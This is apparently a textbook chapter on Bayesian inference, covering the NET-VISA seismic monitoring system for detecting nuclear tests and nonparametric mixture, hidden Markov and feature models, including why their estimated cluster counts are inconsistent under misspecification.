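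Since 2001 the data centre has grouped arrivals into events with a program called Global Association (GA). GA divides the Earth's surface into cells, searches each cell for combinations of arrivals that a single event could explain, and resolves overlaps with rules that are hard to tune. It ignores stations that should have detected an event but did not.

Human analysts then correct GA's list and add events it missed. GA misses nearly a third of the events in the magnitude range of interest, and about half of the events it reports are spurious. The analysts' full list is the Late Event Bulletin. The Reviewed Event Bulletin contains only the events on that list that meet stricter criteria, such as detection by at least three of the network's primary stations.

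### What the model assumes

*NET-VISA* (Arora, Russell and Sudderth, 2013) describes a model much like the radar model in BLOG, with seismic events in place of aircraft and arrivals in place of blips. Events follow a Poisson process with an average of 4.6 per hour. Each additional unit of magnitude makes events ten times rarer, and they are equally likely at any depth down to 700 km.

The location prior is a mixture that gives a weight of 0.999 to a density concentrated around past events and spreads the remaining 0.001 evenly over the globe, to allow for explosions in unexpected places. At 4.6 events per hour, the uniform part amounts to about 40 events a year.

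Each event can produce 14 types of wave at each station, including fast compression waves (P waves) and slower shear waves (S waves). The probability that a station detects a given type depends on the event's magnitude, depth and distance. A missing arrival therefore counts as evidence against an event, as a missing blip does against an aircraft. The model learns the detection probabilities separately for each station, but its estimates for stations with little data stay close to the network average.

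Standard tables predict when each wave should arrive, and the model adds a random error. Arora and colleagues found that a Laplace distribution, in which large errors are more common, fits the errors better than a normal one. If the Laplace scale is one second, an arrival six seconds late is about 36 times as probable as under a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. This makes the program less likely to reject a real event because of one badly timed arrival.

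False alarms follow a separate Poisson process at each station, with directions and slownesses spread evenly over their ranges. A wave's energy does not die away smoothly, and later peaks often trigger the detection software again. These repeats, called coda arrivals, make up as much as half of all arrivals and resemble the arrival that triggered them. If the model treated them as independent false alarms, the search would add false events to explain why several stations had detected similar signals twice. The model therefore allows any arrival to trigger another one shortly afterwards.

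### Scoring an event

NET-VISA gives each proposed event a score, which is the ratio of the probabilities of two hypotheses. Under one, the event happened and produced the arrivals assigned to it. Under the other, there was no such event and those arrivals were false alarms or coda. The score is the product of

- the prior density of the event's place, depth, time and magnitude
- a factor of 1 − d for each wave that a station did not detect, where d is the probability of detecting it
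- a factor of d × f ÷ g for each assigned arrival, where f is the density of its measurements if the event produced it and g is their density if it was a false alarm or coda.

The logarithm of the score is a sum, so one can see how much each part contributes. Arora and colleagues give figures for a magnitude 3.5 event north of New Zealand. The figures cover only arrivals that the software detected, and leave out one that the analysts added by hand:

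| Contribution to the log score | Analysts' version | NET-VISA's version | GA's version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three assigned arrivals | +35.9 | +36.2 | +29.3 |
| Location prior | −10.9 | −9.9 | −17.2 |
| Everything else | −11.7 | −10.3 | −13.9 |
| Total | 13.3 | 16.0 | −1.8 |

GA's version is worse because one of its rules excludes a type of S wave reported without the matching P wave, which is what the nearest station had reported. GA used an arrival from another station instead and placed the event 8 degrees (about 890 km) from the analysts' location. NET-VISA allows for the possibility that the station missed the P wave.

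An event's log score depends on the units of measurement, because the prior density has units, like the density for a second aircraft in a naive sampler. Measuring time in minutes instead of seconds would add 4.1 to every log score, so a log score of 16 does not mean that the odds in favour of the event are e¹⁶ to 1. NET-VISA deletes events with log scores below zero, but this cut-off is partly a convention. Users can raise it to get fewer spurious events, but they will also miss more real ones.

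### The search

The program works on half an hour of events at a time and then moves forward by 15 minutes. It starts by treating every new arrival as a false alarm or coda, and then changes this explanation with four kinds of move:

1. The birth move treats each arrival as the P wave of an event at the surface. The slowness gives a distance, the direction gives a bearing, and together with the arrival time they give a candidate event. The program scores points around each candidate using all the arrivals, refines the best one and sets it aside with its arrivals. It repeats this until no candidate scores above the cut-off.
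2. The improve-arrival move assigns an arrival to the event and wave type that explain it best, or returns it to the false alarms and coda if no event explains it better.
3. The improve-event move tries 100 random changes to an event's place, depth, time and magnitude and keeps the best.
4. The death move deletes events that score below the cut-off.

The program repeats the second and third moves 1,000 times before it deletes anything, so a new event has time to collect arrivals.

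NET-VISA uses births and deaths, as trans-dimensional samplers do, but its search is heuristic and almost always accepts only improvements. Arora and colleagues found it faster and more accurate than simple MCMC. But it returns a single best list of events, with no probabilities for the alternatives. For the event near New Zealand, the posterior had more than one peak, and NET-VISA reported a peak about 2 degrees from the analysts' location.

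### How many events it finds

Several tests have compared NET-VISA with GA, using the analysts' bulletins as the reference:

| Period | Events in the reference list | GA missed | NET-VISA missed | Share of GA's events unconfirmed | Share of NET-VISA's events unconfirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One week in March 2009 | 832 | 30.3% | 11.5% | – | – |
| 2009, magnitude 3–4 only | 27,294 | 27.4% | 11.1% | – | – |
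| 27.5 hours after the Tohoku earthquake, March 2011 | 1,078 | 30.7% | 20.0% | 38.2% | 1.6% |
| Three months from June 2012 | 7,898 | 25.0% | 13.7% | 52.5% | 49.8% |
| July 2018 to July 2019 | – | 30.3% | 13.6% | 55.9% | 52.5% |

For the one-week test, Arora and colleagues trained the model on data from the following April to June. They counted an event as found if the program placed one within 5 degrees and 50 seconds of it. NET-VISA's advantage was largest for weak events. There were only 36 events between magnitudes 2 and 3, of which NET-VISA missed 11% and GA missed 50%. NET-VISA did slightly worse than GA on the 31 events deeper than 400 km.

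Arora, Russell and colleagues (2010) divided their data into a training set, a validation week and a test week in *Global seismic monitoring as probabilistic inference*, the first report on the system. The results in both papers come from the validation week, which is a weakness because developers normally use validation data to adjust a program. The figures for all of 2009 come from *Unifying Logic and Probability*, which does not describe how the test worked.

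The data centre ran the other three comparisons itself. In 2012, both programs processed the same arrivals in near real time. The centre counted an event as found if a program placed one within 18 degrees and 120 seconds of it, using at least two of the same arrivals. The Tohoku test used recorded data, and NET-VISA needed a machine with 160 processor cores to keep up with the aftershocks. During regular operation in 2018–19, NET-VISA's list contained 86.36% of the events in the Reviewed Event Bulletin, and GA's contained 69.75%.

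Over half of the events on each program's list in 2018–19 did not appear in the reviewed bulletin. Some of these were real but too small to qualify for it, so the share of spurious events was lower than the table suggests. NET-VISA's main advantage in normal periods is that it misses fewer events, as it reduces the number of unconfirmed events only slightly.

In two trials, two analysts also checked events that NET-VISA had proposed but that were missing from the existing lists. The first trial covered three days that the centre had already analysed in full. The analysts accepted 42 of 116 proposals as real, and six of the 42 met the criteria for the reviewed bulletin. The second trial used five days of data from which the centre had removed the events that analysts originally found with a separate scanning tool. The analysts accepted 75 of 177 proposals, and 33 of those met the criteria.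 The first trial is better evidence that NET-VISA finds events that the whole process missed, while the second shows how much it could help at an earlier stage. The analysts rejected more than half of the proposals in both trials.

### Would the prior hide a test in a quiet region?

A location prior learned from earthquakes assigns a lower probability to events in places that have had few earthquakes. A country could choose such a place for a secret nuclear test, and the model might then miss the test.

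NET-VISA's developers reply with the example of the North Korean test of February 2013. Its log score was 821.5, and the location prior contributed only −12.7. If the prior had contributed −23.8, the lowest value for any event in that year's results, the test would still have scored 810. NET-VISA also located the test well, with an estimate 0.75 km from the entrance to the test tunnel, according to *Unifying Logic and Probability*.

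This shows that the prior has almost no effect on an event that many stations detect clearly, but we can infer little from it about weak events. The North Korean site was also not an extreme case. Its location term was near the middle of the range for that year, and the ten years of records used to build the prior may have included the country's 2006 and 2009 tests.

The event near New Zealand is a better guide. If it had happened somewhere as quiet as GA's location, with the same evidence from the arrivals, its log score would have been 8.7 instead of 16.0. It would still have passed the cut-off at zero, but not a cut-off of 10. The evenly spread part of the prior gives every place at least a thousandth of the density it would have if all places were equally likely, so the prior can lower the log score by at most 6.9 compared with an even prior. Each of the three arrivals in NET-VISA's version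 added between 8.8 and 14.8. The penalty for a quiet region is therefore smaller than the contribution of one clear arrival, and it can exclude hardly any events except those already close to the cut-off.

For weak events, the prior may do more harm by shifting their estimated locations. When the arrivals fit several places about equally well, the prior favours the one with more past earthquakes. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square km, so an error of 2 degrees would send the inspectors to the wrong place.

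In 2023 Arora, Arora and colleagues reported that removing the prior produced many more events, but not necessarily better ones. Combining an even prior with another change to the model gave slightly worse results than the existing version. There are too few nuclear tests to measure how either version performs on them, so such comparisons depend almost entirely on earthquakes.

### Learning from the analysts

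NET-VISA learns most of its probabilities from the Late Event Bulletin, so the analysts' omissions can bias the model. Suppose that ten stations each detect a certain kind of weak event with probability 0.2, and that the analysts record only events with at least three detections. The recorded events will average 3.5 detections, and the model will learn a detection probability of 0.35. It will then give too much weight to each station's lack of a detection as evidence against such an event.

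Omissions also distort the tests, because a real event that the analysts missed counts as an error when NET-VISA finds it. Arora and colleagues checked for such events in the records of regional networks, which have many more stations in their own areas. Of 132 events that a US network had recorded, the analysts' bulletin contained 4 and NET-VISA's list contained 19. In Kazakhstan the figures were 11 and 19 out of 65. In Japan each list contained about 2% of 1,565 events. Some of NET-VISA's unconfirmed events are therefore real, but the results from Japan suggest that its advantage over the analysts varies a lot between regions.

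NET-VISA could also reinforce its own mistakes, because in its original operational setup it updated many of its probabilities every week from the last 60 days of the analysts' bulletin. Some events in that bulletin had come from NET-VISA's own proposals, including any mistakes the analysts had accepted. The bulletin was probably also biased toward GA's output, because the analysts started from GA's list. If so, the comparisons with GA understate NET-VISA's advantage.

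### From experiment to starting point

NET-VISA began producing a regular list alongside GA's in July 2017. Since January 2018, all the analysts have reviewed its additional events after they finish with GA's list. *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA in the IDC* (Ali, Qorbani and colleagues, 2023) reports that reviewing these added about 4.6% to the number of events in the Late Event Bulletin. The increase is much smaller than the difference between the two automatic lists because analysts were already finding by hand many of the events that GA missed, so much of the benefit of a better automatic list is that it saves them work.

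By 2025 the data centre was adding NET-VISA's events to its Standard Event Lists, the automatic lists that it sends to member states. *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA to Incorporate Long Term Priors* (Shashkin, Khukhuudei and colleagues, 2025) describes a change to the training. The program learns its probabilities once from five to ten years of data and keeps them for a year or more, instead of relearning them from recent months. This should make the results more consistent and reduce the influence of any single mistake in the bulletin. The gain in accuracy was small. Shashkin reports that the overlap with the Late Event Bulletin rose from 77.0% to 78.0% in a test on eight weeks of data.

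According to the annual report that CTBTO published in June 2026, Working Group B, the committee of member states that oversees verification, agreed in 2025 that analysts should start from NET-VISA's list, with the long-term probabilities, instead of GA's. Analysts had started from GA's list for more than twenty years.

### Modelling the raw signal

NET-VISA cannot use signals too weak to trigger the detection software. Its planned successor, SIGVISA, skips detection and models the recorded ground motion directly. *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore, 2016) represents each wave as a general shape, with a sudden rise and a gradual decay, multiplied by finer fluctuations. The fluctuations depend on the rock the wave passes through, so events close together tend to produce similar ones. For example, a station at Mudanjiang in China recorded closely matching signals from five North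 Korean nuclear tests.

SIGVISA learns these patterns from past events. A weak signal at a single station can be enough to detect and locate an event if it matches the pattern for a particular place. The program explores possible lists of events with a reversible-jump sampler instead of NET-VISA's heuristic search.

Moore tested SIGVISA on seismic data from the western United States for the two weeks after a magnitude 6.0 earthquake near Wells, Nevada, in February 2008, and compared the results with a reference list of events from regional networks with more stations. SIGVISA found two to three times as many events as the systems that rely on separate arrivals, including NET-VISA, and its average location error was a quarter of theirs. Matching signals also suggested that some of the events it found that were missing from the reference list were real.

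The period after a large earthquake probably suits this method, because many aftershocks happen close together and produce similar signals. But the first nuclear test at a new site would have no earlier signals to match, so Moore looked separately at events in places with no history of nearby events. SIGVISA detected at least as many of these as the existing systems did, including several that the human analysts had missed. The twofold to threefold improvement, however, applies to the full set of events. In 2020 the data centre still regarded SIGVISA as a promising research project.

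## Letting the number of clusters, states or features grow with the data

NET-VISA's developers knew what kind of object they were looking for and could tell from past bulletins how often to expect one. Someone sorting articles by topic or dividing a recording by speaker may not know how many groups there are or what each looks like. Nonparametric models therefore set no upper limit on the number of groups. Any finite data set uses a finite number of groups, which can grow as more data arrive.

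The choice of model depends on how the observations relate to the groups:

| Each observation belongs to | Model | Example |
|---|---|---|
| one group | Dirichlet process mixture, or a mixture with a prior on the number of components | news articles with one topic each |
| one state, which depends on the state before it | infinite hidden Markov model | a meeting where people speak in turn |
| any number of features at once | Indian buffet process | photographs that each show several objects |

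### The Dirichlet process mixture

A mixture model adds together several distributions, called components, and a cluster is the set of data points that come from one component. A Dirichlet process mixture has infinitely many components. The usual way to describe its prior is the Chinese restaurant process, in which customers stand for data points and tables for clusters. Customers enter one at a time. If n people are already seated, the next one chooses as follows:

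a table with m people: m ÷ (n + α)

a new table: α ÷ (n + α)

The concentration parameter α controls how readily new clusters form. If α is 1 and ten customers sit at tables of six, three and one, the next customer joins them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 1/11, and starts a new table with probability 1/11. Xie and colleagues used the same rule in 2025 to calculate the probability that a classifier's next example has a new label.

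Adding up the probabilities of a new table gives the expected number of clusters for N data points, a formula that appears in Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues (2022), *Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components*:

α/α + α/(α + 1) + … + α/(α + N − 1)

With α = 1, the expected number of clusters is 2.93 for ten points, 7.49 for a thousand and 14.4 for a million. With α = 5, it is 27 for a thousand points. Modellers often put a prior on α. *Computational strategies and estimation performance with Bayesian semiparametric Item Response Theory models* (2021), which analyses test answers, chooses that prior by calculating how many clusters it implies before any data arrive.

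The order in which customers arrive does not affect the probability of a grouping. With α = 1, the probability that the first two customers share a table and the third sits alone is 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The probability that the first sits alone and the other two share is also 1/6. A program can therefore treat any data point as the last to arrive.

The base distribution, from which each new cluster draws its parameters, determines what the data in a new cluster look like, which the restaurant process leaves open. Suppose ten measurements averaging 0 form one cluster, every cluster has a standard deviation of 1, and α is 1. An eleventh measurement is 4. If the base distribution for cluster means is normal, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, the new measurement starts its own cluster with probability 0.93. The probability falls to 0.60 if the base distribution's standard deviation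 is 100, and to 0.13 if it is 1,000.

A modeller who chooses a very wide base distribution to seem neutral therefore makes new clusters less likely, because the distribution spreads its probability over more values and leaves less for values near 4. Barnard had asked how probable the data are under "something else". Here the base distribution determines that probability, and can do so poorly. With a reasonable base distribution, the model handles surprising data well. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Nonparametric Models* (2011) points out that observations far from all earlier ones can form a new cluster instead of distorting an old one.

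### A prior on a finite number of components

Richardson and Green fitted galaxy velocities with mixtures that have a finite but unknown number of components, and they placed a prior on that number. Statisticians call this a mixture of finite mixtures. Some components may have produced no data yet, so *Generalized mixtures of finite mixtures and telescoping sampling* (2020) distinguishes the number of components from the number of clusters, which are the components that have produced data.

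*Mixture models with a prior on the number of components* (Miller and Harrison, 2015) showed that these models have a restaurant rule too. A table with m customers has weight m + γ, where a larger γ favours components of more equal size. The weight of a new table depends on the prior on the number of components, on γ, and on the numbers of customers and tables so far.

The two rules can agree on small data sets and differ greatly on large ones. Miller and Harrison's simulations use γ = 1 and a prior in which k + 1 components are 0.9 times as probable as k. With these settings, if ten points form three clusters, the next point starts a fourth with probability 0.105, compared with 0.091 in a Dirichlet process with α = 1. If a thousand points form three clusters, the probabilities are about 1 in 93,000 and 1 in 1,001. A fourth component would probably have produced some of the thousand points,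 so the lack of a fourth cluster is evidence that there are only three components, whereas a Dirichlet process always has infinitely many unused components.

The priors also imply different cluster sizes. When 100 points form two clusters, a Dirichlet process makes a split of 99 and 1 about 25 times as probable as an even split, while a mixture of finite mixtures with γ = 1 makes every split equally probable. The probability that the smaller cluster has five points or fewer is 0.45 under the Dirichlet process and 0.10 under the mixture of finite mixtures.

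This difference remains after the models are fitted to data. When Miller and Harrison simulated points from three components, the Dirichlet process mixture tended to add tiny extra clusters and the mixture of finite mixtures did not. *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency* (2013) shows that more data does not always fix this problem. However, the two models gave very similar estimates of the overall distribution of the data, and Chaumeny and colleagues found that their clusterings were also often very similar in practice. The choice between the models therefore matters most when the goal is to count the groups.

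### Clusters that should stay small

In a Dirichlet process, a new point is more likely to join a large cluster than a small one, which *An Alternative Prior Process for Nonparametric Bayesian Clustering* (2008) calls the "rich-get-richer" property. As the data grow, each cluster's share of the points settles at a fixed fraction. With α = 1, the largest cluster contains about 62% of the points on average, whether there are a thousand or a million.

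Assuming that each cluster grows in proportion to the data is reasonable for topics, since a newspaper that prints twice as many articles will probably print about twice as many on politics. The assumption is wrong for record linkage, where each cluster is one person's records, because a hospital group that merges a hundred times as many files mostly adds new people.

Suppose a file has 10,000 records, with an average of two per person. A Dirichlet process needs an α of about 3,980 to give the correct expected number of people, 5,000. With the same α, the expected number for a file of a million records is 22,000, or about 45 records per person. If people still average two records each, the correct number is 500,000. Clear evidence in the records can overcome this prior, but in doubtful cases the prior favours merging two people into one.

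*Microclustering* (2015) gave a name to the property that record linkage requires, which is that cluster sizes grow more slowly than the data. Zanella and Betancourt (2016), in *Flexible Models for Microclustering with Application to Entity Resolution*, argue that the number of records per entity should stay small even in large data sets. *Large-scale entity resolution via microclustering Ewens–Pitman random partitions* (2025) states the requirement for files of tens of thousands of records or more:

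- The size of the largest cluster grows more slowly than the number of records.
- The number of clusters grows in proportion to the number of records, and so does the number of clusters of each fixed size.

No model can meet this requirement and keep all the convenient properties of the restaurant process. John Kingman proved in 1978 that if the probability of a grouping does not depend on the order of the data or on how many more points will follow, then in the long run every cluster must contain either a single point or a fixed share of the data.

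One way to give up the second condition is to let α grow with the file. If α is always 0.398 times the number of records, the expected number of people is half the number of records. The prior probability that two given records match is 1/(1 + α), so it falls from about 1 in 4,000 for the file of 10,000 records to about 1 in 400,000 for the file of a million. The true share of matching pairs falls in the same way, as it did for the two hospitals' files.

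*Random Partition Models for Microclustering Tasks* (2020) puts the prior directly on cluster sizes. If 60% of people have one record, 30% have two and 10% have three, the average is 1.5 records per person. A file of 10,000 records would then cover about 6,700 people, and a file of a million about 670,000. A hospital may well know roughly how many records its patients have, and this is easier to check than a value of α.

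### A sequence of states

Mixture models ignore the order of the data. In a recording of a meeting, order matters because whoever is speaking now will probably still be speaking a quarter of a second later. A hidden Markov model represents this with a sequence of unobserved states, here the speakers. Each state has its own distribution of sounds and its own probabilities for the next state. In the standard version, the modeller must choose the number of states in advance.

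*The Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Beal, Ghahramani and Rasmussen, 2001) removed this limit. It gives each state its own restaurant process and adds a shared second process, the oracle, that keeps track of all the states visited so far. Without the oracle, a newly visited state would have no earlier transitions to repeat, so its process would choose among infinitely many states and move to another new one with probability 1. The sequence would never return to a state it had left.

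Suppose Ann is speaking. In the recording so far, Ann has followed herself 12 times, Ben has followed her 5 times and Cara never has. The modeller adds a bonus of 2 for staying in the same state and gives the oracle a weight of 1, so the weights total 20. The probabilities are then 14/20 for staying with Ann, 5/20 for moving to Ben and 1/20 for drawing the next speaker from the oracle. In a draw from the oracle, each known state has a weight equal to the number of times it was drawn there before, and a new state has a weight of 1. If earlier draws produced Ben twice and Ann and Cara once each, the probability of drawing a new speaker is 1/5. Combining both steps, the next speaker is Ann with probability 0.71, Ben with 0.27, Cara with 0.01 and somebody new with 0.01. Cara has never followed Ann, so her probability comes entirely from the oracle.

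Beal and colleagues tested their program on the letters ABCDEFEDCB repeated 30 times. A perfect model needs ten states although there are only six letters, because C is followed by D on the way up and by B on the way down. They started the program with between 1 and 128 states, and it always converged to ten, occasionally moving to nine or eleven.

In 2006 Yee Whye Teh and colleagues gave the model its now standard form, the hierarchical Dirichlet process, which left out the bonus for staying in the same state. *Beam Sampling for the Infinite Hidden Markov Model* (Van Gael, Saatci and colleagues, 2008) describes this form as a shared list of weights, one for each of infinitely many states. Each state's transition probabilities vary randomly around these weights, so different states can lead to the same successors.

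Without the bonus, the model may switch between states much too fast. Fox, Sudderth and colleagues (2009), in *A sticky HDP-HMM with application to speaker diarization*, show that it can split one speaker's sounds among several redundant states and jump rapidly between them. The prior does little to discourage this, and the extra states fit the sounds more closely. Their "sticky" version adds a parameter κ, which makes the average probability of staying in state k

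(αβₖ + κ) ÷ (α + κ)

where βₖ is the state's weight on the shared list and α now controls how closely the transition probabilities follow that list. If βₖ is 0.2 and α is 1, the average is 0.2 without the correction and 0.9 with κ = 7. At those probabilities and four steps per second, the average turn lasts 0.3 seconds without the correction and 2.5 seconds with it.

Fox and colleagues tested the model on speaker diarization, the task of working out who spoke when. The data were 21 recorded meetings, typically with four to six speakers, and the program did not know the number. The error rate is roughly the share of speaking time that a system labels wrongly:

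| Method | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Sticky model | 17.84% |
| Best system in a 2007 competition | 18.37% |
| Same model without stickiness | 23.91% |
| Sticky model, one normal distribution per speaker | 34.97% |
| Non-sticky model, one normal distribution per speaker | 36.89% |
| Dirichlet process mixture that ignores order | 72.67% |

Stickiness, the correction for fast switching, lowered the error by only about 2 percentage points when each speaker's sounds had to follow a single normal distribution. It helped much more when they could follow a mixture of normal distributions, so a good model of the voices mattered even more than stickiness.

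The sticky model narrowly beat the competition winner only because it was run for longer on one difficult meeting. With runs of equal length, its error was 19.01%, slightly worse than the winner's. The winning system needed extensive tuning on similar recordings, whereas Fox and colleagues' program set its parameters separately for each meeting, although they gave it a strong prior in favour of staying in the same state.

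A sticky model still assumes that a state's chance of ending at each step doesn't depend on how long it has lasted. This assumption fitted the meetings reasonably well. *Infinite Structured Hidden Semi-Markov Models* (2014) gives Morse code as an example where durations need their own model, because a dot and a dash are the same tone and differ only in length.

### Several features at once

Suppose each photograph in a collection may show any combination of four objects, one of which is a telephone. A mixture model would need up to 16 clusters, one for each combination, and would treat the telephone in one cluster as unrelated to the same telephone in another. A feature model needs only four features, one for each object, which can be present or absent in each photograph.

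Griffiths and Ghahramani, in *Infinite Latent Feature Models and the Indian Buffet Process*, proposed a prior for this situation in 2005. Customers again stand for observations, but now each takes several dishes, which stand for features:

1. The first customer takes a random number of dishes from a Poisson distribution with mean α.
2. Customer i takes each dish that m earlier customers chose with probability m/i.
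3. Customer i then adds a number of new dishes from a Poisson distribution with mean α/i.

With α = 2, the second customer takes on average one of the first customer's dishes and one new one. Every customer takes two dishes on average, but later customers take fewer new ones. The expected number of different dishes taken by N customers is α times the harmonic number, 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/N. For α = 2, that is 5.9 features for ten observations and 15.0 for a thousand.

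Griffiths and Ghahramani tested the model on 100 photographs of up to four objects: a $20 bill, a glass Klein bottle, a prehistoric handaxe and a mobile phone. The program found about seven features. The four most common perfectly indicated which objects were present. The rest recorded small differences in position, which arose because the researchers had placed the objects by hand. The model had no other way to represent a shifted object, so it used more features than there were objects.

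The parameter α determines both the total number of features and the number per observation. The number per observation always follows a Poisson distribution, so with α = 2, about 14% of photographs would have no features at all. *Restricted Indian Buffet Processes* (2015) allows any distribution for the number per observation, which would suit a collection where every photograph shows exactly two objects. *The convergent Indian buffet process* (Ohn, 2022) instead makes the expected total number of features approach a limit as observations accumulate.

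### Sampling without a limit on the number of groups

Gibbs sampling works for all these models. In a Dirichlet process mixture, the program removes one data point, treats it as the last customer and multiplies each table's probability by how well the point fits there. The calculation for the measurement of 4 was one such step.

Miller and Harrison proved that the same sampler works for mixtures of finite mixtures, without reversible-jump moves, if the program uses their restaurant rule. On the galaxy velocities, it gave five and six components a probability of 0.191 each, close to Richardson and Green's 0.182 and 0.199. Moving one point at a time is especially slow in these models because a new cluster must start with a single point and the prior makes tiny clusters improbable. The program therefore also uses Jain and Neal's split–merge moves. For record linkage, *(Almost) All of Entity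 Resolution* (2020) describes a similar shortcut called the chaperones algorithm.

For the Indian buffet process, the program updates each feature of each observation in turn and occasionally proposes new features. In *The Indian Buffet Process*, Griffiths and Ghahramani (2011) concede that their simple version is a heuristic because the order of its updates depends on the current state, which violates an assumption of MCMC.

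Gibbs sampling is also slow for sequences, because neighbouring states depend strongly on each other. Beam sampling updates the whole sequence at once. Suppose Ann's state leads to the states of Ann, Ben, Cara and Dan with probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.06 and 0.03, leaving 0.01 for all others, and the current sequence contains a move from Ann to Ben. The program draws a random threshold between 0 and 0.2, say 0.05, and for this round allows only moves with a higher probability. From Ann, that leaves the moves to Ann, Ben and Cara. Only finitely many sequences remain, so the program can use the standard algorithm for ordinary hidden Markov models. It draws new thresholds in each round, so it excludes no state permanently and still converges to the exact posterior.

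Van Gael and colleagues compared the two samplers on 800 observations from a model that cycled through four states. The beam sampler found the structure in far fewer rounds, and its results depended less on the prior. Fox and colleagues found that a sampler with a fixed maximum number of states converged faster still. They set the maximum at 15 for the meetings, well above the number of speakers, and the program never came close to using all 15. A model with this limit could not represent a meeting with 20 speakers.

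Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. They search a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the posterior. This is usually faster on large data sets, but it often understates the uncertainty. It may also settle on one plausible grouping and give almost no probability to another that fits about as well.

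## Reading a cluster count when the assumed shapes are wrong

A mixture model with no limit on the number of components still assumes a shape for each one, usually a normal distribution. If a real group has a different shape, the model can cover it with several components. The extra components improve the fit to the data but make the component count a less accurate estimate of the number of groups.

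### Convergence to the closest model

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior of a wrong model becomes confined to the parameter settings with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. There may be more than one such setting, and the posterior need not converge to any one of them, as with a fair coin in a model that allows only a 0.4 or 0.6 chance of heads. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, studied models with infinitely many parameters, including mixtures. These posteriors also concentrate near the distribution with the smallest divergence from the truth, provided that this divergence is finite, the prior gives enough probability to distributions near the closest one, and the model is not too complex for the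 amount of data.

The closest model may still give the correct answer. In one of Kleijn and van der Vaart's examples, a regression that wrongly assumes normal errors still finds the right curve. Counting components is harder because there is often no closest model with a finite number of them.

Suppose the data come from a single heavy-tailed Laplace distribution. The best single normal distribution has a divergence of 0.072 per observation. Two normal distributions with the same centre, one narrow and one wide, reduce this to about 0.007. A standard approximation, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), gives the log odds in favour of the second component as

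n × (reduction in divergence) − ½ ln n for each extra parameter

The second component adds three parameters: a mean, a variance and a weight. With 50 observations, the odds are about 14 to 1 against it. With 200, they are more than 100 to 1 in favour. If a third component removed another 0.005, it would become worthwhile at about 2,300 observations. The benefit of a component grows in proportion to n, but the penalty for its parameters grows only with the logarithm of n, so any improvement eventually justifies another component.

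### Extra clusters when the shapes are right

A Dirichlet process mixture can overcount even when it assumes the correct cluster shape. In *A simple example of Dirichlet process mixture inconsistency*, the data come from one standard normal distribution. The model's components are normal with the correct variance of 1, their means have a standard normal prior, and the concentration parameter α is 1. As the data grow, the posterior probability that there is only one cluster goes to zero.

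The restaurant process gives a prior probability of 1/n to putting all n points in one cluster. It gives only 1/(n(n − 1)) to each grouping that separates one point from the rest, but there are n such groupings, so together they are about as probable as the single cluster.

The likelihood does not favour the single cluster either. In a large sample, putting a point at 0 in its own cluster multiplies the likelihood by about 0.71, and doing the same with a point at 3 multiplies it by about 6.7, but the average over all points is 1. Splits that separate one point therefore contribute about 1 to the odds of two clusters against one, splits that separate two points contribute 1/2, splits that separate three contribute 1/3, and so on. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit but slowly, passing 5 after 83 terms and 10 after 12,367.

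*Inconsistency of Pitman–Yor Process Mixtures for the Number of Components* (Miller and Harrison, 2014) extended the result to many other component shapes and to any true number of components. With α fixed, the posterior probability of the true number never converges to 1. This mattered in practice because geneticists had used such posteriors to count the populations in a sample, such as one of 216 impalas.

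A mixture of finite mixtures avoids this problem. Agostino Nobile proved in 1994 that its posterior converges to the true number of components if the assumed component shapes are exactly right.

### When the shapes are slightly wrong

Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved what happens without that assumption. The posterior probability of every finite number of components goes to zero as the data grow, provided that:

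- The true distribution is not a finite mixture of the assumed shapes, but such mixtures can come arbitrarily close to it, and the prior gives positive probability to those within any given divergence.
- Similar parameters give similar components, and no two different sets of components and weights produce the same mixture.
- If a component's parameters run off to extremes, the component becomes either infinitely spread out or infinitely concentrated.

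Normal components with unknown means and covariances meet the last two conditions. The amount of misspecification makes no difference to the conclusion.

The proof has two steps. First, the condition on the prior guarantees that the posterior concentrates around the true distribution. Second, for any number k, mixtures with at most k components cannot come arbitrarily close to the truth. If a sequence of them did and their parameters stayed bounded, the sequence would converge to a mixture with at most k components, so the truth would be a finite mixture, contrary to assumption. If some parameters instead became extreme, a component that kept its weight would become infinitely flat or infinitely narrow, and the sequence could not approach the true density. Some neighborhood of the truth therefore contains no mixture of k or fewer components, and the posterior eventually concentrates inside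 it.

Setting an upper limit on the number of components does not solve the problem, because the posterior then typically concentrates on the limit, as Cai and colleagues show. In their test, the data came from two Laplace distributions, and the prior gave equal probability to each number of normal components from one to six. With more data, the posterior concentrated on six components.

In a test of very slight misspecification, 1% of the data came from a Laplace distribution and the rest from two normal ones. The number of components again kept growing. A third component was arguably correct, because the Laplace points were centred well away from the other two groups, but any further components were spurious.

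### Counting cell types

Biologists use mixtures to count cell types from measurements of gene activity. Cai and colleagues fitted normal mixtures to growing subsets of two gene-activity data sets, one with 3,008 mouse brain cells and 558 genes, the other with 203 samples of human lung tissue and 1,543 genes. With 100 mouse cells, the posterior for the number of components captured the known number of types. As they added cells, it shifted to ever higher numbers. The lung data showed the same pattern.

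Whenever the data set was large enough, the posterior was concentrated on a few cluster counts and looked certain. A biologist who analysed only one data set would have had no warning that doubling the number of cells would change the answer.

The theorem does not predict how fast the count grows, and that depends on how wrong the shapes are. Chaumeny and colleagues analysed nearly the same mouse cells, which belong to seven known types, using ten genes. They compared components with a full covariance matrix, which allows genes to vary together within a cluster, and components with a diagonal one, which does not. They also calculated a single representative clustering from each set of posterior samples. The last column measures how well that clustering agrees with the known types, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce:

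| Model | Most probable number | Clusters in the representative clustering | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite mixtures, full covariance | 8 | 9 | 0.38 |
| Dirichlet process, full covariance | 8 | 8 | 0.38 |
| Finite mixtures, diagonal covariance | 16 | 14 | 0.33 |
| Dirichlet process, diagonal covariance | 18 | 15 | 0.35 |

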